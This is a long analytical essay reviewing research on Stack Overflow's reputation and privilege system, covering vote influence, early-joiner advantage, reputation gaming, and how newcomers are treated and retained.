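Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral tested how a single vote affects later votes on a news site whose readers rate one another's comments. They needed to randomise because a comment with a high score may simply be good and attract more upvotes anyway, as Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 comments a false upvote or downvote at random. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25 percent higher on average. False downvotes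 had no such lasting effect because other readers corrected them.

But the effect depended on the subject. Positive ratings snowballed on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about IT or economics. This makes it harder to apply the result to a site for programmers, who can run an answer's code to see whether it works and so may rely less on what others thought of it. However, the study changed only a comment's rating, while votes on Stack Overflow also decide which answer a reader sees first.

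Two computer scientists at Notre Dame, Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger, ran a similar test on Reddit. They gave randomly chosen new posts a single upvote or downvote, left others alone, and checked the scores of all 93,019 posts four days later. A single vote had a big effect on the final score, as Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reported.

In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt's group reported four experiments in which they gave people other kinds of success. In one, they contributed to 100 of 200 new projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter that had no backers yet. According to the State University of New York, 70 percent of the projects they funded went on to attract other donors, compared with 35 percent of the rest. A test with 200 online petitions found no significant effect of extra signatures. However, when van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it in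 2016 with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of starting signatures, the more signatures they gave a petition, the more it went on to collect.

Doubling people's starting money did not double their success, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), and help had the most effect on people who started with very little. The constant $a$ in the model would produce this pattern. With $a = 1$, doubling a post's votes from 1 to 2 raises its weight only from 2 to 3.

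Nearly all of this evidence concerns songs, comments and projects. A person's reputation accumulates over many posts, so luck can average out over a few hundred answers in a way it can't for one song. But votes may influence the writer as well as other voters. In Jiang's experiment, a single anonymous upvote made people more likely to write another answer. An early user who gets votes easily therefore has more reason to keep writing.

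### Timing or skill?

Researchers cannot randomly assign joining dates to programmers, so studies of the site itself have to compare people who joined at different times and probably differ in other ways too. The most useful of these studies is *From Asking to Answering*, in which Bachschi and colleagues looked at 1.19 million active users (those with at least five posts) in data up to July 2019. Answering matters here because most high-reputation users earned their points that way. In Wang and colleagues' study, 78.5 percent of users got most of their reputation from upvotes on answers.

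About 375,000 of the active users, or 31.5 percent, had never posted an answer. Of those who joined from 2014 on, only about half posted one within two years of registering, and that share was falling. In a statistical model that controlled for users' profiles and main tag, each additional year of account age was associated with 17.9 percent higher odds of having ever answered, which compounds to about five times the odds over ten years.

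The yearly figure overstates the effect of joining early, because an older account has also had more time to post an answer. Somebody who registered in 2018 had at most a year and a half. The two-year figures avoid this problem, since they give everyone the same amount of time, and they still show a decline. What they can't show is the cause. The paper passes on the complaint of newcomers that the low-hanging fruit is gone and that a crowd of fast answerers takes whatever is left. But later users may also have included more beginners, who had less to answer with. (Among users who did answer, those with newer accounts got there after slightly fewer questions, about 5 percent fewer for each year. This doesn't fit a simple story of rising barriers, although people who registered recently had less time to ask many questions first.)

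Bachschi and colleagues also asked whether a strong elite in a tag keeps others from answering. In the raw data, fewer users had answered in tags where the top tenth held a larger share of the reputation. In the full model, people in such tags were more likely to answer, but only after asking more questions. Neither result deserves much weight. The model gives each tag its own baseline, which should absorb almost everything that differs between tags, including how concentrated reputation is.

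Little of the reputation in the large tags came from the past year. That year accounted for 8 percent of all reputation in Python, the highest share among the 25 large tags, and 2 percent in .NET. If points had come in evenly since 2008, each year would have supplied about 9 percent. Part of the reason is that recent posts had less time to gather votes, which is also part of the early users' advantage.

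Skill and effort matter as well. Livan, Pappalardo and Mantegna (2022), in *Quantifying the relationship between specialisation and reputation in an online platform*, fitted a separate model for each year from 2009 to 2019 to compare people who were using the site at the same time. In ten of the eleven years, the best predictor of getting at least one answer accepted was specialisation, or sticking to a narrow set of tags. The number of posts was the next best predictor. The models leave out how long each person had been a member, so they don't show how much an early start helps when users are equally specialised and busy.

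Most users contribute very little, no matter when they joined. *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A portals* (2019) cites an earlier analysis of 63,863 questions in which only 7.8 percent of users had answered more than five. Stack Overflow's *Thanks a million, Jon Skeet* (2018) calculated that Jon Skeet's C# answers made up over 1.5 percent of all C# answers on the site. He joined in 2008, but an early start alone doesn't explain his 34,000 answers. Those answers averaged 11 upvotes each, though the average doesn't show how much is due to their quality and how much to nine years of search traffic.

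Another way to separate skill from accumulation is to rate people by a method that doesn't add up points. StackRating's *An Elo-based rating system for Stack Overflow* uses a version of the Elo system for rating chess players. Two users on its list had almost the same reputation, 10,014 and 10,013 points, but their Elo ranks were 4,534,144th and 7,434th. Even if the rating has faults, people evidently reach similar scores in very different ways.

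A better test would use the tag for a new programming language, where there are no old answers and nobody has a head start. If long-standing members still collected votes faster than recent ones for answers of the same quality, posted at the same speed, something other than unanswered questions and old answers must be helping them.

### Status that does not lapse

Jon Ericson, a former community manager at the company, writes in *The meristocracy theory of community* that the reputation system starts out as a meritocracy, in which other people's votes show trust and trust brings powers. But in his view, once somebody has earned every privilege, further votes stop mattering and "the site functions a lot more like an aristocracy". He calls the combination a meristocracy, in which authority comes from status and status comes from ability.

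Ericson wrote the post after a quarrel with some experienced users, who were angry that he had restored a deleted question about why the makers of curl, a software library, give it away. One possible explanation, he thought, was that he had interfered with a small group's authority to do as it liked. A kinder one was that the company asks these users to enforce quality, gives them only blunt tools, and then scolds them for using those tools. He later added a note at the top of the post saying he blamed the system the company had designed, not the users.

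Users with high reputation can expect to keep their privileges much longer after losing other users' confidence than elected officials can expect to keep office after losing voters' confidence. Someone with 25,000 points has every privilege, and a downvote removes only 2 points. This person would need to receive about 11,000 downvotes, with no upvotes in between, to lose the power to close questions.

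The usual reply is that late joiners can still earn high reputations. Vlad Mihalcea recounts in *How to get a 10,000 points StackOverflow reputation* that he posted his first answer on 8 May 2014, when the site was more than five years old, and had over 10,000 points 253 days later. He did it by answering questions about Hibernate, a difficult tool for connecting Java programs to databases, which drew dozens of new questions every day. The company made the same point when Skeet reached a million points, suggesting that one of its readers might become the Jon Skeet of Go, Scala or Swift, languages with fast-growing communities. The counts partly support this. Of the 8,823 people with 10,000 points in January 2016, at most 2,660 had that many in August 2012, so at least about 70 percent reached that level in between. But the counts don't record when anybody registered, so some of these people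 may have joined in 2008 and gained points slowly.

The reply shows that new people can still join the group, but Ericson was complaining about what happens after they get in. Mihalcea's points are as permanent as Skeet's. A steady supply of late joiners makes the group larger and more varied, but it doesn't make any member answerable to the site's current users. Only a score that decays or a renewed vote of confidence would do that. New languages help less than they seem to, because the power to close questions covers the whole site. Someone who earned 3,000 points from C# answers in 2009 can vote to close a question about Go today, even if they have never used Go.

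## Does a high score show good judgment about other people's posts?

The privilege ladder makes sense only if people who write well-received posts are also good at editing, closing and deleting other people's. This requires that reputation measure expertise and that expertise carry over into judging posts. Many users take both for granted. Spolsky wrote on Joel on Software that even people who make no effort to earn points respect high scorers for "their demonstrated knowledge and helpfulness". Some research suggests that very high scores do reflect expertise. There is much less evidence that experts make good moderators, and some evidence suggests they don't.

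### Does reputation measure expertise?

Most reputation comes from upvotes on answers, and some of those votes presumably come from people who tried the answer and found it worked. *Analysis of the Reputation System and User Contributions* (Movshovitz-Attias, Steenkiste and Faloutsos, 2013) describes a site that depends on a small number of experts for many of its helpful answers. But showing that high-reputation users write the best-rated answers would prove little, because the same votes produce both the ratings and the reputation.

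Wang and colleagues found that 13.8 percent of the users they studied, all with at least 1,000 points, had earned more than half of their reputation from upvotes on questions. In a separate sample of 50,000 users with 100 to 1,000 points, the figure was 22 percent. One person had 38,202 points, enough for every privilege on the site, and 89 percent of them came from a single question with 6,808 upvotes. Asking a good question can take skill, but that many upvotes may mostly show that a lot of people had the same problem.

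The share of reputation that comes from answers rises with the score until about 40,000 points and then levels off. Wang and colleagues conclude that reputation is a better guide to expertise among the highest scorers. Users gain the power to close questions at 3,000 points, well below that level. The points for a question upvote doubled in 2019, after the study's data were collected, so the share of users who earned most of their score from questions has almost certainly grown.

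Sheer volume also raises a score. Leaving aside bounties, the daily cap and points from questions, someone who has written $n$ answers has a reputation of about

$$R \approx n\,(10u + 15a - 2d)$$

where $u$ and $d$ are the average numbers of upvotes and downvotes per answer and $a$ is the share of answers that askers accept. With no acceptances or downvotes, 600 answers averaging half an upvote and 30 answers averaging ten upvotes both come to 3,000 points. Downvotes do little to separate the two authors, since an answer costs its author points only if it gets more than five downvotes for every upvote.

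Popularity and speed also affect scores, because an upvote is worth 10 points however hard the problem was. When the company asked users about the reputation system in 2023, one contributor on Stack Exchange said they earned most of their points from questions on the network's list of popular questions. The answers they thought most valuable, on specialist subjects, might be accepted and get one or two upvotes. A regular on the physics site found that answers added to old questions rarely got any votes.

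Even a gold badge in a single subject can overstate a user's expertise. VonC, a user with a million points, earned a gold badge in a programming language after writing more than 200 answers about it. VonC says those answers taught them just enough to see that the language was a poor fit. VonC also has more than 1,300 points for Ruby, another language, despite knowing "next to nothing" about it, because the questions were really about other tools.

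Wang and colleagues propose replacing the total with a "v-index", the largest number $v$ such that a user has written $v$ answers with at least $v$ upvotes each. A single famous answer would then count for very little. They show that the v-index behaves much like the h-index, which rates academics by their citations in the same way. They don't compare the v-index with any independent measure of programming skill, so it may just summarize the same votes more neatly.

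### What high scorers do with other people's posts

The best evidence in favour of high-reputation users concerns their willingness to do the work. In a Kyoto University thesis, *Analyses of User Behavior and Social Incentives in Q&A Communities*, Vargo examined 650 closed questions from 2013 to 2015 that had at least five downvotes, one answer and one edit. Half of the roughly 1,530 edits came from people with over 2,000 points who had neither asked nor answered the question. They could earn no reputation for these edits. They also tended to edit earlier than the askers, making 52 percent of their edits before the first answer, compared with 28 percent for the askers. They did not seem to be chasing badges either, since in a sample of 39 such editors, the pace of editing did not slow after 500 edits, when the last editing badge is awarded.

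These figures don't measure the quality of the edits. They also partly reflect the site's editing rule, since someone with 2,000 points can edit at once while everyone else needs approval from reviewers. Still, they are evidence against the idea that high scorers care only about points.

Vargo found that the most frequent comments on bad questions, and those with the most votes, included unconstructive criticism. Users with higher reputation did not leave more constructive comments than other users. Vargo concludes that reputation identifies the people who do the most valuable editing but is not a good guide to other helpful conduct. Ericson, the former community manager, suggested that if the company wanted experienced users to be nicer to newcomers, it could try mentoring instead of giving out more tools for enforcing standards.

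For Vargo's thesis, two raters, one of them a programmer with over twenty years' experience, scored the first answers to 384 heavily downvoted, closed questions on a scale from 0 (no answer) to 4 (complete). The average was 3.41, so people had evidently understood these questions well enough to answer them almost completely. The sample included only questions that had received an answer, which many bad questions never do, and an answerable question can still break the rules. Still, the result suggests that voters often close questions that could have helped the asker.

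### The suggested-edits study

*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of reviewers' decisions. It draws on 3,888,805 edits that users without the editing privilege proposed between 2011 and May 2023. Reviewers accepted 84.33 percent and rejected 15.67 percent. The percentages exclude 147,453 edits that the software rejected because somebody else had changed the post in the meantime.

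To learn why reviewers rejected edits, two of the researchers classified 690 rejected edits chosen at random, and their classifications agreed well. About 53 percent made little or no improvement, usually by changing only the formatting. Another 20 percent used the edit to ask a question, leave a comment or do something else that belonged elsewhere. The researchers classed 25.5 percent as harmful, but this includes 37 edits that changed code to no purpose, for example by renaming a variable. Without those, about 20 percent of the rejected edits were spam, vandalism, errors or deletions of something important.

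So reviewers catch a fair amount of real damage, but the study doesn't show how often they make mistakes. The researchers gave every rejected edit in the sample a reason for its rejection, with no category for edits that reviewers should have accepted, and they didn't examine accepted edits in the same way. They report that reviewers often reach different decisions on similar formatting edits, which is plausible given how many rejected edits were trivial. But they don't give a rate of disagreement, either for similar edits or for two reviewers looking at the same one.

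The study is more informative about what predicts acceptance. For each characteristic of an edit or its author, the researchers calculated Cliff's delta,

$$\delta = P(A > R) - P(A < R)$$

where $A$ is the value for a randomly chosen accepted edit and $R$ the value for a randomly chosen rejected one. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to have higher values, and a delta of 1 means that every accepted edit beats every rejected one. The editor's reputation had a delta of 0.28. The share of their earlier suggestions that reviewers had accepted did better, at 0.38, the highest of the 35 characteristics. Part of that lead is an artefact, because the researchers gave first-time editors an acceptance rate of zero. Their averages imply that first-timers made about 18 percent of the accepted edits and 37 percent of the rejected ones. A rough correction for this lowers 0.38 only slightly, so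 a person's record at editing does seem to predict their next edit better than their general score does.

The acceptance rate for suggested edits rose from 66 percent for editors with up to 200 points to 94 percent for those with 1,201 to 1,400, then dipped to 89 percent in the next group. People with more points may suggest better edits, or reviewers may go easier on them. The researchers raise the second possibility but say they can't tell from their data whether it is true. Hiding the editor's name and score from half of the reviewers would show whether reviewers favor people with more points.

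All of this concerns people who have not yet earned the editing privilege. For reviewers, who have earned it, nobody seems to have published how their accuracy varies with reputation. This is difficult to measure because people below the threshold cast no binding votes to compare. The company may have useful data, since Ericson mentions in *The Puppet Race* (2017) that it occasionally slipped fake junk edits into the queue to check that reviewers were paying attention. Comparing the results with reviewers' scores would be a start, although spotting obvious junk requires attention more than judgment.

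### Faked and gifted points

Some reputation doesn't reflect anyone's honest opinion of a post. For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues searched two Meta sites for "voting ring" in March 2018 and read a random sample of 1,697 of the 8,551 posts they found. In 74 of the sampled posts, users described manipulation, which the researchers sorted into six types.

| Type | How it works |
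|---|---|
| Voting ring | Friends, or one person with several accounts, upvote one another's posts |
| Bounty gaming | An asker awards a bounty to a friend's answer, or offers one so that friends will upvote the question |
| Revenge voting | Someone downvotes a run of posts by a person they have a grudge against |
| Badge hunting | A group downvotes a question to −5 and upvotes a member's answer to +20, which earns a badge |
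| Edit gaming | A user makes pointless edits for 2 points each |
| Closing ring | A group targets one person's posts for closure |

Voting rings came up most often, in 26 posts, followed by bounty gaming. These posts are complaints rather than proof of fraud, and voting rings were bound to come first because the researchers had searched for that phrase. Closing rings are the hardest to identify, because a group that regularly closes the same person's questions may be persecuting them, or its members may just be applying the same rules to somebody who keeps breaking them.

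The researchers also wrote programs to find suspicious accounts. One looked for isolated groups whose members kept answering each other's questions within a day. It flagged 111 users, and the site had cancelled votes for 73 percent of them. Another looked for users whose scores had jumped far more than average. In its strictest version, 87 percent of those checked had lost points through cancelled votes. But the site also cancels votes when a voter's account is removed, which can happen at the voter's own request. A user with thousands of upvotes is likely to lose a few this way without cheating, so the 87 percent should not be read as a fraud rate.

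Penalties range from losing points to losing the account. Every day, software looks for suspicious runs of votes and reverses them, and moderators or staff investigate the rest. One user lost 1,820 points in one day. In another case, a moderator deleted the account of a ring member who had contributed little else, while friends who had contributed more got a strong warning and lost the votes. Many of the flagged users stayed active after repeated corrections, one of them after 78. Suspension doesn't permanently remove anyone's privileges. The site sets a suspended user's score to 1 and restores it in full when the suspension ends, as a user pointed out in the 2023 discussion.

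Fraud that the site catches seems to be a small part of most scores. Flagged users with cancelled votes had lost an average of 260 points in the first group, where the average score was about 5,500, and 147 points in the second, where it was about 19,200. Undetected fraud could be larger. Users can also give points away, which is a more basic weakness. One Meta post describes a high-reputation user who awarded bounties to a friend's existing answers to lift the friend to a level with moderation powers. A bounty can be as large as 500 points and doesn't count toward the daily cap, so six bounties of that size are enough to earn the power to close questions.

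### The company's 2023 review

In March 2023, the company asked users on Meta what was great about reputation and privileges, what was broken, and what it could learn from other sites. It said that asking and answering had been much easier in 2009 and that newer users now found it hard to take part. The post drew 71 replies and a good deal of suspicion. A staff member had to assure people that the company had no plans to remove reputation or privileges and did not think the system was broken.

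Many defenders argued that the barrier was useful. One, whose comment received 237 upvotes, said that quantity dilutes quality and that the site should explain its rules before newcomers post instead of punishing them afterwards. Another commenter doubted that privileges were a barrier, since newcomers want to comment but mostly don't care about moderation tools. The most convincing defence came from a long-standing member who claimed never to have cared about the score. This member thought reputation was a reasonable proxy for experience with the site and value to the community, and so a fair basis for basic moderation powers. On this view, someone who closes questions needs enough experience of the site to know its rules, but doesn't need to be a brilliant programmer.

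Critics answered that the site could test that directly. One argued that knowing how to write a good answer doesn't mean knowing what to delete. Several wanted people to earn each power by doing the related task, such as earning the right to edit freely after enough approved edits. The suggested-edits study, published three years later, lends them some support. Another user, a ten-year member, agreed that reputation was a poor sign of moderating ability but thought length of membership might be a better one. Relying on length of membership would favour early members even more than reputation does.

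Users also disagreed about how far expertise matters. One asked why people trusted to edit and close questions on one site should have to start again on another. Someone replied that top users of a mathematics site might close questions about spreadsheet formulas on Stack Overflow because they didn't regard such formulas as programming. This is a good argument for requiring some knowledge of the subject, but it applies just as well between programming languages within Stack Overflow.

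The company said at the end of the consultation that it was only research and would not affect any product decision "now or in the immediate future".

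## How are newcomers treated, and does it drive them away?

Complaints about how Stack Overflow treats newcomers go back to 2008, well before the company's 2023 review, and they combine several different problems. Sometimes a commenter was rude. Often, users downvoted, closed or ignored the question without being rude. Some people feel judged even when others are polite, or never post because they expect to feel judged.

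Raters can score comments for rudeness, and the public data include downvotes, closures and unanswered questions. Researchers can learn whether newcomers felt judged only from surveys and interviews, which may miss the people most put off by that feeling.

### Counting rude comments

The company first tried to measure rudeness in 2012, after years of argument on Meta in which each side could pick its own examples. In *Week 2 of the Summer of Love* (2012), Seth Rogers reported how workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, had rated the attitude of 7,000 comments on questions, with 20 ratings for each comment. Since May 2011, at least 75 percent of the sampled comments were rated positive, and comments were friendlier than three years earlier. But comments on people's first posts were significantly less friendly than the rest in every period.

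Six years later, in April 2018, the company criticised itself much more harshly. Jay Hanlon, its executive for culture and experience, wrote in *Stack Overflow Isn't Very Welcoming* that too many people experienced the site as "hostile or elitist", especially newer programmers and members of marginalised groups. He blamed the company for training users to tell others what they were doing wrong without showing newcomers how to do it right. He wrote, "We know because they tell us", which is good evidence that some people felt this way but doesn't show how many did or whether any left because of it.

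For Stack Overflow's *Welcome Wagon* (2018), 57 employees rated 3,992 comments. By majority vote, they judged 7.4 percent unwelcoming and 0.3 percent abusive. Most of the unwelcoming comments were condescending or impatient rather than insulting. In a second post under the same title, Stack Overflow reported that 525 people from outside the company, some of them moderators, had rated 40,358 comments. In one of its examples, pieced together from real comments, a commenter tells an asker, "Please learn how to use a debugger."

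Punyon and Montrose (2020), in *The Unfriendly Robot*, compared these ratings with what users and moderators had actually reported and removed.

| How the company measured it | Share of comments found unfriendly |
|---|---|
| Users flagged the comment as offensive and a moderator agreed, 2010 to 2018 | 0.105% |
| A user or a program flagged the comment and a moderator agreed, from September 2019 | 0.78% |
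| Median rater from outside the company, 2018 | 3.5% |
| Median employee, 2018 | 6.5% |

The first and third figures differ by a factor of 33. Punyon and Montrose suspected that users were failing to flag comments, so they trained a program on previously flagged ones and had it propose new flags to moderators. Moderators accepted 73 percent of the flags from the program's second version and 64 percent of those from users. Together, the two sets of flags led to the removal of more than four times as many comments as users' flags alone would have.

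None of these figures is the true rate. People told to look for unfriendliness will find more of it than people who are trying to fix a bug, and they disagree about what counts as unfriendly. Four employees found nothing unwelcoming, while three objected to more than a fifth of what they read. The employees' agreement was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, where social scientists usually want about 0.8. The company added that Mechanical Turk workers had agreed much less about five years before, probably referring to the 2012 study.

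Users with high reputation rated comments as unwelcoming about as often as users with low reputation did, and moderators did so more often than ordinary members. So the people with the most power on the site seem to notice the problem, but the ratings don't show who writes the unwelcoming comments.

Newcomers seem to receive more than their share of unfriendly comments. For Stack Overflow's *Research Update* (2019), Julia Silge used the detection program to study comments on first questions. Askers with 11 points or fewer got about 40 percent more unfriendly comments than those with higher scores, and askers whose accounts were less than a day old got about 20 percent more than those with older accounts. Both figures control for question quality, but only in broad categories such as good and bad, so part of the difference may be due to newcomers' bad questions being worse than other people's.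 Quality made a larger difference, as good first questions drew over 70 percent fewer unfriendly comments.

### Rejection without rudeness

In *What a very bad day at work taught me* (July 2019), Sara Chipps, the company's new director for its public sites, offered an explanation of why so many people called the site hostile when so few comments were abusive. She recalls a Friday when the company's engineers objected to a new policy in a long stream of chat messages, and she felt attacked. When she reread the messages that Sunday to find out who had been rudest, she found no insults, only reasonable arguments from many people at once.

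Chipps thought asking a flawed question on Stack Overflow felt much the same. A dozen people might point out the errors in public, and a yellow box then listed the users who had voted to close the question. Removing unfriendly comments had helped, she wrote, but people still felt targeted even without them. She blamed the way the company had designed the process for asking and closing questions. Her evidence is limited to one bad weekend and some survey quotations, but her explanation fits the numbers better than blaming rude users does.

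Rejections should be easier to count than slights. *An Empirical Study on Neophytes of Stack Overflow* (Al Jobair, Mohammad and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.46 million posts from 2020. It defines a newcomer as anyone who had registered in the last 45 days or had no more than 50 reputation points. The figures below for other users are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Share of posts that were | Newcomers | Everyone else |
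|---|---|---|
| Closed | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Marked as duplicates | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Scored below zero | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| Left without any response | 18.3% | 20.6% |

The comparison in the first three rows, which looks bad for the site, has two serious faults. First, "posts" includes answers, but only questions can be closed, and newcomers mostly ask questions while regular users write many of the answers. If questions made up 70 percent of newcomers' posts and 30 percent of everyone else's (shares chosen only for illustration), the closure rates per question would be 6.5 and 5.2 percent, and most of the gap would be gone. Second, downvotes have a similar problem, because voters lose a point only when they downvote an answer.

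The other fault is the definition of a newcomer. The researchers ran their searches in August 2021, and the two searches they print count the 45 days back from that date, so nobody who posted in 2020 could have met that condition. The group therefore consists of people who still had 50 points or fewer in 2021, whenever they had joined. Newcomers whose posts did well in 2020 soon passed 50 points and dropped out of the group, which left those whose posts did badly.

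The last row goes against the paper's argument, since newcomers' posts were slightly more likely to get a response. (This row includes answers, many of which never get a comment.) Newcomers' negatively scored posts were also less likely to go unexplained. About 23 percent had no comment, edit, flag or closure to indicate what was wrong, compared with 32 percent for other users.

Al Jobair and colleagues also read 968 posts by 300 low-reputation users who had registered in 2020, and found that about 49 percent of the posts had run into difficulty. That figure is the sum of posts that were negatively scored, duplicates, closed or ignored, so it may count some posts more than once. The true share could be as low as 38 percent.

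Tickoo, Chauhan and Gupta (2022), in *Friendliness Of Stack Overflow Towards Newbies*, reached the milder conclusion that the site was moderately friendly to new users and not much biased against them. They treated everyone as a newcomer for their first twelve months and found that askers had accepted 72 percent of newcomers' answers, compared with 51 percent of all answers.

Accepted answers can't show how curators treat newcomers, because the asker decides which answer to accept. Someone who answers questions in their first year may also be an experienced programmer with a new account. A site could score very well on this measure if askers accepted every newcomer's answer, even if curators closed every newcomer's question. The counts are also doubtful, since the paper reports 20.8 million answers on the site in late 2021, while Al Jobair and colleagues give 31 million for the same year.

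### Does rejection make people leave?

*One-Day Flies on StackOverflow* (Slag, de Waard and Bacchelli, 2015) reports that about half of all users post only once. According to Al Jobair and colleagues' summary, the study found that new users' posts were removed more often and went without a response more often, but it rejected the claims that new users post more duplicates or choose obscure tags. One-time posters accounted for 15.4 percent of deletions.

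People who post only once can still have had a good experience. A student who asks one question, gets a good answer and spends the next ten years reading the site without posting counts as a one-time poster, just like someone who stops posting after voters close their question within minutes. Al Jobair and colleagues found that 54 percent of the low-reputation users whose posts got no response didn't post again. They don't give the figure for similar users who did get a response, so it is impossible to tell whether the lack of a response made any difference.

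Even with that figure, question quality would confuse the comparison. The company has found that people who ask good questions are more likely to ask again. Someone who uploads a photograph of their homework is likely to get downvotes, and may never have meant to come back. To measure the effect of rejection, researchers need to compare people whose questions are equally good but who are treated differently for some unrelated reason.

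The closest evidence from Stack Overflow itself is about praise. *Good Question!* (2026) compares askers whose questions received an upvote as a treatment with untreated askers. The upvote raised an asker's chance of posting another question by 2.7 percentage points, and of posting anything new by 3.9 points. Jiang's experiment with upvotes on answers found an effect of about the same size.

An upvote also moves a question up the page, where more people see it, so it raised the chance of getting an answer by 7.9 points. Askers may therefore have come back because they got help, not because somebody approved of their question. Among untreated askers, those who got an answer were 6.8 points more likely to ask again. If all of that difference is due to the answer, the share of the upvote's effect on asking that runs through answers is

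$$\frac{0.079 \times 0.068}{0.027} \approx 0.20$$

This estimate is probably too high, since questions that get answers tend to be better. So at least four-fifths of the effect on asking seems to come from something other than getting an answer, most likely the approval itself. The 6.8 points are also a rough upper limit on how much getting no answer discourages people from asking again.

The study doesn't test whether a downvote has the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how downvotes or closure affect an asker's return to Stack Overflow. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reports that Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl showed in 2011 that newcomers to Wikipedia were less likely to stay after experienced editors undid their changes, even when the editors were right to do so. That is the nearest parallel to a correct closure, and it suggests that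 closing a question can make a newcomer less likely to return even when the closure follows the rules.

Edits, a milder correction than closure, seem to do little harm. An edit improves the post and keeps it open instead of leaving the author to fix it alone. *Is It good to be like wikipedia?* examined five years of Stack Overflow data and found that each edit by someone else reduced the author's later contributions by no more than 5 percent. Each substantive edit to a question was associated with 181 percent more upvotes.

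*Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) found the opposite pattern on a Reddit debating forum, where people who commented once and never returned had received fewer downvotes than those who stayed. But people go there expecting disagreement, and a downvoted debater may come back to defend the point, which a beginner seeking help with a broken program has less reason to do.

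The sources don't measure the damage, and I would be overconfident to put a number on it. The company could make a much better estimate from records it already has. Its August 2019 trial cut the number of votes needed to close a question from five to three. The company could compare how many askers came back after their questions received a third close vote before and during the trial, using askers whose questions drew no close votes to check for seasonal changes. This would estimate the effect of closure on people whose questions had met similar objections. To estimate the effect of downvotes, the company could hide negative scores from a randomly chosen half of first-time askers.

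### Warning labels, mentors and a waiting room

The company's remedies provide better evidence than the complaints do. One remedy was a form that guided askers through writing a question step by step. In a randomised test on users with fewer than 111 points, it reduced bad questions by about 5 percent and increased good ones by about 1 percent. Silge found that, after the launch, first questions written with the form drew over 20 percent fewer unfriendly comments than first questions of similar quality written without it. This result is less reliable than the first because users could by then choose whether to use the form.

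Another remedy was a "new contributor" label asking others to be considerate. From 22 August 2018, it appeared on every post a user made in the week after their first one. In *Can Badges Foster a More Welcoming Culture on Q&A Boards?*, Santos, Burghardt and colleagues (2020) measured whether new users posted again between three days and three months after their first question, and how many first questions received at least one comment that a word-scoring program rated as negative.

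To separate the label from seasonal changes, they compared 2018 with the same months of 2017, when there was no label. In simplified form, the estimated effect is

$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{2018} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{2017}$$

Over ten months, the label changed new users' return by 0.13 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Retention was falling in both years, and the label didn't stop the decline. In the first month, the share of first questions that got a negative comment fell by about 1.1 percent. There was no such drop in 2017, but the effect faded. Santos and colleagues suspect that regular users got used to the label.

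The result was similar elsewhere on the network. Of 50 other sites with enough new users to study, only the software engineering site kept more of them, and only briefly. On five sites, including those on travel and English, 5 to 11 percent fewer first questions received negative comments for a short time. Counting negative comments is a crude measure, since condescending comments often contain no negative words. But the retention finding doesn't depend on that measure, and it is strong evidence that asking people to be nice isn't enough to keep newcomers.

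The other approach is to help newcomers before the public sees their questions. Ford, Lustig and colleagues (2018), in *We Don't Do That Here*, ran a month-long mentoring programme on Stack Overflow. They redirected novices who were writing a question to a Help Room on the site, where the novices received feedback on their drafts. They report that editing with mentors improved engagement.

Stack Overflow built something similar into the site. According to its *Introducing Staging Ground* (2024), first-time askers' questions now go to a private area, where users with at least 500 reputation can comment, ask for changes, or mark the question as off-topic, a duplicate or ready to post. The company began testing the idea in 2022 and opened it to all new askers in June 2024.

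During the trials, 50 volunteers reviewed more than 8,000 questions. Stack Overflow (2024) said on Meta that this reduced closures and nearly doubled the rate at which questions succeeded, but it didn't define success. If the rate covers only questions that reached the public site, part of the gain comes from reviewers holding back bad questions, which helps the site's collection of questions and answers but not the people who asked the bad questions. The company also didn't say whether more askers came back, and that was the label's weak point.

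Reviewing takes much longer than casting a close vote, and the company warned that sending every new question through the Staging Ground might overwhelm the reviewers. The worry was reasonable because Stack Overflow gained roughly 1,000 first-time askers a day in 2018, by Santos and colleagues' count. At that rate, the trials covered about as many first-time askers as the site gained in eight days.

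Members soon also argued about the 500-point threshold for reviewers. One thought 500 points was weak evidence that a reviewer understood the site's purpose. Another would have set the threshold lower, reasoning that a mediocre review was better than none. Others noticed that reviewers apparently also needed to have asked a question, which excluded a user with over a million points who had only answered them.

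Experience on Wikipedia also suggests that efforts to keep newcomers may have modest effects. A controlled experiment there, covering 244,060 people across 27 language editions, gave newcomers a home page with suggested tasks. Slightly more of them made a first edit, but they were no more likely to stay. In an earlier study, personal welcome messages slowed the decline in newcomers' editing, while generic invitations sped it up. Praise may take less effort. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) found that positive feedback on Reddit improved later rule-following most among newer accounts, whose next posts also became more like the one that received the feedback.

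### The curators' reply

Jon Skeet, Stack Overflow's highest scorer, defended its regular users in March 2018, after a friend said he was giving up on the site. He attributed most conflicts to a clash between askers who want an answer now and answerers who want to build a lasting collection of questions and answers.

Skeet gives the invented example of someone whose random number generator keeps producing the same numbers. He would guess the cause at once but ask for the code to make sure, and if he was right, he would close the question as a duplicate. Even though he had been polite and the asker had a solution, the asker might well conclude that the site is full of traffic cops who enjoy their power. Chipps described the same experience from the asker's side a year later.

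They disagree about what to do. Skeet insists that some questions are bad, and that a newcomer who makes an effort can write an acceptable one, even if it takes them longer. He says askers owe it to the people helping them for free to research the problem first, narrow it down and present it clearly, and that answerers owe them good faith and concrete suggestions in return. He condemns rude regulars, but says he has probably seen more rudeness from askers, which casual visitors miss because those questions are usually closed and deleted. The company could check this by running its detection program over deleted comments.

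The essay barely covers the curators' other grievance, the volume of questions. Established users complain of "help vampires", who post questions they could have answered themselves with a little effort. Bachschi and colleagues take the rising number of unanswered, deleted and moderated questions as a sign that quality was falling. They may be right, but stricter curation would also increase deletions. Curators' fatigue is plausible but hard to measure. A volunteer who is tired of explaining the same mistake can cast a close vote in seconds, while explaining it again takes several minutes and earns no reputation unless it is posted as an answer.

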